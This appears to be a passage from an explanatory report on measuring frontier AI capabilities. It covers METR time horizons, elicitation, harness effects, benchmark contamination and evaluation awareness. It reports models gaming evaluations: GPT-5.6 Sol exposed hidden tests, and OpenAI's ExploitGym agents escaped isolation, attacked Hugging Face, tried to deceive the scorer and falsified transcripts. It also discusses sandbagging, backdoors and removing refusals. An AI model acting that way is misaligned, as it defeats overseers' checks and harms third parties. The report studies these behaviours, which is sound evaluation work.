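METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. When METR (2026) released it in January, it classed 31 of them as taking people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the other 26. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian count 29 per cent of tasks across the whole suite as having an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

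Evaluators need long tasks because they can't find an agent's upper limit without tasks that it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's task length estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

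METR computes these intervals by resampling. It repeatedly draws a new set of task families, tasks and runs from its existing data, refits the curve each time, and measures the spread of the results. Much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. GPT-5's estimated horizon also rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs.

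The logistic curve also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian question. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, since release dates aren't used to fit the curves.

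The gap between the suite and real work is bigger. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers, and quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks are unrealistic. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Wrong human times would change the scale of the chart but not which tasks an agent completed. The lack of opponents and penalties is more serious for estimating the risk of a break-in, where one careless command can alert the staff. METR accepts much of this. It says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it, and that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

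In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He says the gap has been widening. This is good evidence against treating a 16-hour horizon, for example, as the ability to replace two days of an employee's work. It is weaker evidence about danger, because the data come from tasks that employees happened to give agents, whereas an attacker can choose a target that suits the agent.

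### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

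METR's estimate of the horizon depends on what it does with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and all of them come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them robust.

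Each way of handling a cheating run requires an assumption about something nobody observed. If evaluators count the run as a failure, they assume that the model could not have solved the task honestly, though it may have just found an easier way. If they discard the run, they assume that the remaining runs are typical. Here, discarding runs also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. If evaluators count the run as a success, they assume that a similar shortcut would exist in real work.

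The choice should therefore depend on the claim being tested. If a model copies the answer from the scorer, the run gives no evidence about whether it can write a large program. But the hypothetical developer wants to know whether its agent can get into places it shouldn't. An agent that breaks out of its task to find a hidden file has shown some of that skill, even if its horizon score falls as a result.

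METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, not on the time horizon. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest capability update. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

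The update also includes tasks that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a horizon from automatically scored tasks overstates what models can do when success depends on judgement. Success is much clearer in many network attacks, where an intruder usually finds out at once whether a password works.

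### Errors that more runs reduce, and errors they don't

More runs on the same network reduce the luck of individual runs. They don't reduce the luck of having built that particular network. Suppose the developer tests its agent on N different networks, K times each. Let σ² be the variance of the agent's success rate from one network to another, and w the average variance between runs on the same network. The variance of the overall success rate is then:

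> σ²/N + w/(N × K)

With a fixed total of 60 runs, the second term is always w/60, but the first term shrinks as the number of networks grows, so one run on each network is best for estimating the average. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) uses this result to justify running a coding agent once on each of 20 versions of a task. If an agent's average success rate is 30 per cent and its rates on different networks have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the standard error is about 6 points with one run on each of 60 networks and about 10 points with ten runs on each of six networks.

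Running an agent once on each network cannot show whether it always beats some networks and never beats others, or has the same moderate chance against all of them. To also learn how much an attacker would gain from repeated attempts, a developer has to run the agent several times on at least some of the networks.

Neither more runs nor more networks will correct a systematic error. For an AI model that acts as a judge of answers, *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) separates the expected squared error of the estimated success rate into two parts:

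> expected squared error = bias² + variance/N

N is the number of scored runs, and increasing it does not reduce the bias. Suppose the scorer on the invented network wrongly accepts one failed run in ten. An agent that never succeeds will have a measured success rate of about 10 per cent. After 1,000 runs, the 95 per cent interval would be about 8 to 12 per cent, so the developer would be very confident in a wrong estimate.

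The software that runs the agent can also bias the results. When METR moved to a new system for running its tests, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower, and repeating the runs on the new system would only have confirmed the lower scores. Repeating runs doesn't correct for an agent that fails on purpose either. And if none of the simulated networks has security staff, testing on 60 of them gives a more precise success rate, but only against undefended companies.

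## Elicitation: getting an agent's best performance

Elicitation is the search for setups in which an agent performs better. In the hypothetical example, the agent reached the restricted file only after its engineers gave it a notebook and a better prompt, and an attacker could add both.

In its 2024 guidelines, METR gave three reasons for this search. People may modify a model after its release, especially if they can copy its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Even if nobody can modify the model, users will try prompts and tools that the evaluators never considered. A developer could also train a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while it keeps most of the underlying skill, but this is harder if outside evaluators are trying to raise the score.

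The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved a model's performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have.

### Removing refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an evaluator who asks a released model to attack a network may learn only that it refuses. A developer can instead test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for managing severe risks, OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons.

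METR expects a small amount of extra training to remove most ethical refusals. It groups these refusals with less obvious habits, such as wrongly claiming to be unable to use the internet, or doing half of a task and suggesting that somebody else finish it. An agent that ends its run on the invented network with a list of recommended next steps has done much the same thing as refusing.

Removing refusals makes an agent willing to attempt more tasks but doesn't make it more skilled. The resulting score applies to a user who has already got past the refusals, and doesn't measure how hard that is. Some reluctance may remain. Redwood Research argues that a general aversion to harm would show up in many tasks, so helpful-only training would probably remove it, but that this training might miss deliberate underperformance on a few important tasks. A model may also underperform without being reluctant.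 For example, if evaluators ask it to fool a detector that reads its internal computation, it may imitate what a human would write in reply instead of working out how to fool the detector.

### Prompting

A prompt can supply facts and suggest a way of working. METR lists facts that a model may reasonably lack, such as the current date, how its tools work, and what language models tend to be good and bad at. Evaluators may add such a fact if the same text could go into the prompt for every task. For example, they may tell the agent that its notebook keeps its contents between commands, but not that the mail server and the payroll server share a password, because that gives away part of the solution for a particular network.

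A poor setup can also make a model look weaker than it is. In separate experiments, METR ran two open-source agent programs and its own very simple agent on the same model, and both open-source programs did noticeably worse. An evaluator who had started with either one would have underestimated the model and might not have noticed.

The AI Security Institute tells its researchers to try every prompting technique that could improve performance, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. Even if they try every technique on a list, they cannot test every possible prompt.

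### Tools and scaffolds

In terms of the games described earlier, a command line gives the agent more possible actions, and a notebook gives it more information on which to base its strategy. METR includes both in its minimum setup, which gives an agent room to reason before it acts, a command line whose output it can see, and some way to manage long tasks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its "context window", and the record of a long attack soon outgrows it. The scaffold then has to drop, shorten or store part of the record.

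Engineers may misjudge which tools suit a model. Redwood Research notes that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A scaffold modelled on human working habits might have limited those checks and lowered the agents' results.

A failed test can't show what the agent would do with a tool that nobody has built yet. When the agent succeeds, the test may not show how much its tools contributed. For example, if engineers give an agent a program that finds and exploits weak passwords on command, its success shows that the agent and the program are dangerous together, but the agent may have only typed one line.

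### More computation per attempt

Evaluators can let an agent think longer before each action, take more actions, or generate several candidates and choose among them. METR used all three methods. It allowed its agents 500,000 tokens per task, intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. In its most elaborate agent, the model proposed eight actions at each step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. These choices didn't count as outside help because no human expert intervened during the run.

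The agents' success rates had stopped rising by 500,000 tokens. This is evidence that more tokens would not have helped those agents, but a different scaffold might have made better use of the same number. For example, an agent that keeps forgetting which passwords it has tried can use up any number of tokens retrying them.

Some measures of capability omit this source of improvement. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed basing shared limits on AI capability partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια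 και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Two agents built on the same model would get the same perplexity score even if only one could take over a network.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. For elicitation, evaluators train the model on one set of dangerous tasks and test it on another. They can give it demonstrations to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own approaches and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

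If a model has a skill but doesn't use it, a few examples may be enough to bring it out. But Redwood Research describes several ways training could fail to elicit a model's best performance. Demonstrations are expensive, and a model that imitates people may do worse than it would with a strategy better suited to its own strengths. Reinforcement learning can find such strategies, but only if the model happens to try them and the graders recognise good work. A task like hiding messages in innocent-looking text may have more possible methods than the model can try or engineers can suggest.

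Training can also add the skill that the evaluators meant to detect. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt, so success after that training would show little about the original model. Evaluators can reduce this risk by making the training tasks less like the test tasks, but then they can be less sure that the training removed whatever was holding the model back on the test, including any deliberate underperformance.

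OpenAI says its testers should fine-tune a model in some cases, such as when it plans to release the model's weights. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI promised in the previous version of the policy to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, and alleges that OpenAI ignored this promise.

### METR's 2024 procedure

Evaluators cannot pursue every improvement, so they need a rule for when to stop and what to do with the failures that remain. METR proposed one in its 2024 guidelines. The evaluators improve the agent on a development set of tasks and take the final score from a held-out test set, which they don't use for tuning. They read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds:

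| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on almost any task | The agent submits an answer without checking it, with most of its budget left | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such failures on the development set |
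| Tradeoff: an easy fix for some tasks may hurt others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it as if it were spurious, or fix it on the development set and count what remains as failure |

Evaluators keep improving the agent until they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the five most important.

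METR wanted to estimate the score an agent would reach after a moderate amount of further work, without having to do all that work, so it allows evaluators to count a spurious failure as a success. Suppose again that the invented agent succeeded in three of its ten runs and refused in four. Harding and Sharadin would discard the refusals and get a success rate of 50 per cent, while METR's most cautious option would count them as successes and give 70 per cent. Evaluators could avoid guessing by rerunning the four with a helpful-only model and measuring how many succeed.

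The procedure includes checks on the evaluators. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to confirm that every failure has a permitted explanation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score, METR treats it as a sign of manipulation. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one.

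METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The distinction between spurious and real failures is the weakest part of the guidelines, because whether a fix is obvious depends on who is judging. One of METR's examples of a real failure is an agent that can't compress everything it needs from a long task into its context window. METR acknowledged that better tooling might fix such failures, and a later result on a set of puzzle games shows how much difference tooling can make.

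### Early measurements of the gains

Also in 2024, METR measured how much training and tooling had improved agents built on GPT-4. It used 195 fairly easy tasks in programming, server repair, research and estimation. The original GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, completed 5 per cent of them with a simple scaffold. OpenAI's June 2023 version completed 30 per cent with the same scaffold. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent produced a gain of about the same size.

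METR's own additions, including better tools and the choice among eight actions, raised the rate from 30 to 38 per cent, but the improvement was not statistically significant. METR concluded that it is important to train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before evaluating it. More tentatively, it concluded that dramatic gains are hard to find after a developer has done that training well, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

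These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and METR listed reasons to distrust them even then. It had chosen some of the tasks because a GPT-4 agent could sometimes do them, which exaggerates differences between agents at about that level. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4. But it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, so someone with full access to the weights might have achieved more.

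### The AI Security Institute's protocol and current practice

The AI Security Institute treats elicitation as an experiment that other researchers should be able to repeat. Under its checklist, researchers must set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a small pilot study, and keep test material out of whatever they use to tune the agent.

The invented team would not have met these standards. It added the notebook and changed the prompt at the same time, so nobody can tell which helped. The improvement may even have been luck. If the two setups were equally good, all three successes would still fall in the second set of ten runs about one time in ten. The finding that the agent can reach the file still holds, but the next team won't know what to try first on a new model.

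The institute also has its researchers report techniques that did not work, to avoid duplicated effort. These reports also help anyone assessing a claim that a model cannot do something, because the strength of that claim depends on what the evaluators tried. The institute accepts that elicitation remains partly a craft, and that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It is also interested in using elicitation for forecasting, since what a model can do today with a lot of help may indicate what later models will do with little.

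Developers' published policies are less specific. OpenAI commits to testing with the most capable system settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. It combines automated tests with "deep dives", which may include expert red teams and laboratory studies. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting this policy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to OpenAI's upcoming model Astra, which had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a wider tightening of standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

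*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17 per cent. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company may test more thoroughly than its score suggests, but outsiders can't rely on it doing so.

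### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out each game's rules and goal by experiment, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The games don't test dangerous capabilities, but they are useful here because ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, published results for one model in two setups on the day of its launch in September 2026.

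ARC Prize calls its scaffolds "harnesses". Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own developer designed for managing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

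| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two figures that people usually compare, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the Provider Adapter leads by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. More reasoning greatly improved the model's score on the Standard harness, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. It made little difference on the Provider Adapter.

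An evaluator with only the Standard results could easily have concluded, wrongly, that scores were approaching a limit somewhere in the sixties, because the last two increases in effort added 4.5 and 3.4 points. Repeating the runs would have made that estimate more precise without correcting it.

The Provider Adapter adds two features. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it uses "compaction", which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from a shorter version. OpenAI had drawn attention to these features two months earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest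 moves when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both features enabled, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

### Whether the second harness revealed an ability

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9 per cent score was achieved by a model combined with a harness, whereas OpenAI sells the model. Discussing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, OpenAI said that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and deploys them the same way in its products. On that view, the Standard harness understates what the model can do because it withholds reasoning the model normally relies on.

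Several facts favour OpenAI's view. The weights were the same in both tests, and neither setting contains any information about the games, so the adapter can't have supplied the answers. The settings also aren't enough for a high score, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with them, although on a different set of games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who called the result a "meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

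However, the Standard harness partly tests how well a model decides what to remember. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games while choosing its own notes, and the adapter takes over some of that work. The 99.9 per cent score is therefore good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games, but not that it can manage its own memory through plain notes.

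The more the additions to a model do, the stronger the case for calling the combination a new system. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no such tools. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 per cent to completing every level when run in a harness from Nvidia. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model without knowing what Nvidia built into the harness.

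Evaluators can report both results, but which one matters depends on their question. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same interface. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, when the comparable figure was 62.7. For a danger estimate, the higher score matters if an attacker could build the same setup. Almost anyone could build this one, because the adapter uses documented features that any paying developer can switch on. The best result with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000, than the best one on the Standard harness, at $26,000.

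The agent performed better with the adapter, but its performance is harder to understand because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. An evaluator who follows METR's procedure and reads transcripts to find out why an agent failed would have less to read.

### What people could extract, and what deployment might unlock

Redwood Research calls elicitation "human-bounding" when it stands in for the people who will use a model, and "generalization-bounding" when it stands in for the model's own behaviour in deployment. The same techniques can serve both purposes, but the elicited behaviour must be at least as dangerous as what those users would achieve with the model, in the first case, or what the model would do in deployment, in the second.

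For human users, the evaluators compare their red team with the attackers it represents. Attackers can use methods that other people publish, but so can the red team. The AI Security Institute asks how well each kind of attacker could elicit a model, how much they know about the subject, and how much computation they can pay for. A lone criminal might copy a published prompt but not run a large group of cooperating agents. A test with heavy elicitation may therefore greatly overstate what that criminal could do, even though it is realistic for a well-funded state.

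A skilled red team is not enough to bound what the model might do by itself. Suppose the hypothetical developer also uses its agent to maintain its own servers, and worries that the agent might attack them unasked. Such an attack would not depend on an outsider's skill, so comparing the red team with likely attackers does not help. The developer needs a substitute for the agent, such as a version trained to attack as well as it can. The developer then has to argue that the real agent would not do better in deployment than this version does in the test. That argument can fail even if the red team is excellent, for example if months of work on the servers have taught the agent things that no short test could reproduce.

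### A ceiling or a floor

Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on a model's performance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework regards the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch replied that evaluations give a lower bound, but that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities".

The disagreement becomes clearer if one asks what each bound requires. Let T be the setups that the evaluators tested and D the setups that people or the model itself could use in deployment. For a fixed task:

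An agent's best result in testing is a lower bound on its best result in deployment if the best setup used in testing is also available in deployment. Adding a buffer to the test result gives an upper bound if no setup available in deployment beats the best test setup by more than that buffer.

The first condition is easier to check, but it can fail. If the evaluators tested a helpful-only model and the developer releases one whose refusals nobody can bypass, users may never be able to reproduce the tested result. The result is also a lower bound only if the agent solved the tasks rather than recalling memorised solutions.

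The second condition involves setups that nobody has tested. Redwood Research makes it more manageable by considering only a "stationary" deployment, one in which the model and its surroundings don't change, and by repeating the test whenever they do. OpenAI speaks of a lower bound because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, so it is talking about a deployment that does change. The two positions are compatible so far, since a test can set an upper bound on what an agent can achieve in the current deployment but only a lower bound on what it can achieve once those techniques have improved.

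Even for March, the ceiling depends on the size of the buffer. AI Lab Watch wants developers to add, as this buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would achieve, and criticises OpenAI for not mentioning one. Past gains are an unreliable guide to that estimate. Adding METR's 8-point gain from 2024 to Astra's 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness would have put the ceiling at about 71 per cent, far below the same model's score with two more features switched on. METR never proposed this use of its figure, and the tasks were different, but neither work provides a better-founded buffer for an agent's next scaffold.

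OpenAI's decision rule also needs an upper bound on what the model can do. If the model scores below preset levels on all the automated tests, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A lower bound can support that conclusion only if OpenAI sets those levels far enough below the real danger to leave a buffer, and readers of the policy can't tell how large that buffer is.

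OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how the lack of an upper bound on capability affects a decision. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities because the evidence was too weak to establish an upper bound. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* concluded that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems. That conclusion required only a lower bound, because a model that crosses the threshold in one realistic setup has crossed it.

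A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat its tests as techniques improve, and tighten its safeguards if the results show greater danger. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding may require new safeguards even when the model itself hasn't changed. A developer that publishes the weights loses this option because it can't recall the copies. Its estimate of the agent's best performance would then have to account for every technique invented later.

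## What the agent knows and believes during the test

If an agent in the invented network test enters an administrator's password correctly on its first attempt, it may have worked the password out from clues in the employees' files, seen it in training data that included the same practice network, or found it early in the run in a folder where an engineer had left it. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the agent would perform against a real company. The result may also depend on whether the agent believed the network was a simulation, because a model may stop when it concludes that its target is real.

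Evaluators therefore need to find out what the agent already knew about the task, what it learned during the run, and whether it took its surroundings for a test, a simulation or the real world. These are all part of the agent's information state, which is everything it knows, believes or cannot tell apart at a given moment. Describing an agent's beliefs does not require it to be conscious. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) needs to assume only that a system behaves as if it were reasoning about its situation. Its example is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode.

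### Solutions in the training data

Models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which may include the tasks in a test and their solutions. Evaluators call this contamination. A contaminated score overstates how well the model would do on tasks it has never seen.

One way to check for contamination is to write new tasks or alter old ones. The developer could rebuild its practice network with different passwords and put the weaknesses on different machines. If the agent's success rate fell from 60 to 20 per cent, memory would be a likely explanation, provided the new network was no harder than the old one. Engineers could compare the difficulty of the two networks by testing an older model on both, provided its training ended before the original network became public.

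Small changes to a task may not stop a memorised plan from working. For example, renaming the machines won't hinder an agent that remembers what kind of weakness to look for. Large changes are more likely to alter the difficulty, which makes comparison with the original task less reliable. Once somebody publishes a new task or uses it in training, evaluators can no longer assume that it is new to the agent.

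### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Evaluators can also ask a model what it remembers. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem consists of a bug report and the code from before programmers fixed the bug. The model writes its own fix, which must pass tests it cannot see. SWE-bench Verified tests coding rather than a dangerous capability, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks progress in autonomous software engineering.

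OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) investigates whether the models or the problems were responsible for the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82. Some tests accepted only a fix that used a particular function name, which the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that were not in the description. If nobody could pass those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent.

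The faulty problems helped to reveal memorisation, because a model could hardly pass their tests without details that the descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included this parameter and the approximate version of the software that introduced it.

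OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem and could change its approach based on the answers. It also had the official solution, so it could have revealed the answer. A second model checked for this in the strongest cases, and people then reviewed those cases by hand. All three models reproduced details of some problems. GPT-5.2 supplied the exact fix after seeing a fragment of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix when shown only the problem's identifier.

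The audit is strong evidence that these models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained as a result. A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out, and one that can't may still have benefited from seeing the problem. OpenAI compares the second case to a student who saw the exam questions beforehand without memorising the answers, and reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

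OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI has since audited that set too, and reports that leading models' pass rate on its public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately for the longer term, although these cost more to produce and grade.

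Like the agent that knows only factory-set passwords, one that has memorised an attack on a published weakness can still harm companies that haven't repaired it. The developer could report separate results for published weaknesses and for ones its engineers invented. The first would be more relevant to badly maintained networks, and the second to well-maintained ones.

### Hints and transcripts

During a run, an agent learns from its instructions and the results of its commands. Evaluators can find out which missing facts held it back by giving it a series of hints, each revealing a little more than the last. The results below are invented.

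| What the instructions reveal | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about passwords | 2 |
| Two of the servers share a password | 5 |
| Which two servers share it | 15 |
| The password itself | 17 |

The largest improvement comes when the agent learns which two servers to try. The developer might conclude that the agent can carry out most of the attack but can't find that connection by itself. An insider could reveal it, so the 15 successes matter if the developer is worried about insiders, while the 2 successes are more relevant to an attacker who knows nothing about the company.

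However, besides supplying a fact, a hint reveals that a solution exists and where to look for it. An agent that has already found the first server's password may not have thought to try it on the second. The hint would help that agent as much as one that had never found the password. To separate the two cases, the developer could add a version of the task that reveals only that a solution exists, and check the logs to see whether the agent had already found the password.

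These logs, or transcripts, record the agent's commands, the replies and often its written reasoning. If an agent opened a file containing a password at step 40 and used the password at step 300, it probably got the password from the file, though it may have guessed it or remembered it from training. An agent may also no longer have a fact that appears earlier in the transcript, because the scaffold may have dropped or shortened that part of the record. Agents may also tamper with the transcript, as some of OpenAI's did in July 2026.

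### OpenAI's agents and the scorer

That month, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must use one specified weakness to attack a piece of software and retrieve a secret flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The three published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

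Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. Within hours they found a way to produce the correct flags without attacking the software. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for the required method. According to METR, OpenAI's version had no such check, but because the agents believed it did, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

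Their interest in the scorer was also the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 others mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' runs. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and notes that an agent might want such records to learn about the scorer. The ranking of the two motives is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

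METR did not separately measure whether the agents thought Hugging Face was a real company or part of a simulation, but the agents' reasoning provides good evidence on this. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another called what it had found a real security breach. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task. OpenAI also describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The agents knew that they were in an evaluation and often recognised that Hugging Face was outside it, which an evaluator would have missed by asking only whether they thought they were in a test.

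The evidence has gaps. Agents had falsified commands or results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications that METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. System resets had also erased parts of some transcripts, along with the agents' memory of them. One agent found messages that it didn't remember sending. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and found that they often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

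The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, even while working out how to falsify their commands. METR isn't sure why, but suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning. If so, the reasoning of models trained differently might be a less reliable guide to what they believe.

The shared messages also affect estimates of success rates. Each agent could use whatever hundreds of others had discovered, so its results don't show what it could have done alone. An evaluator who assumed the agents were isolated would have misjudged what they knew and wrongly treated their runs as independent.

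### Measuring evaluation awareness

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. Kovařík and colleagues distinguish a system's general understanding of how its developer trains, tests and deploys it from its ability to tell whether it is currently being trained, tested or deployed. OpenAI's agents knew that they were being evaluated but misunderstood how the evaluation worked.

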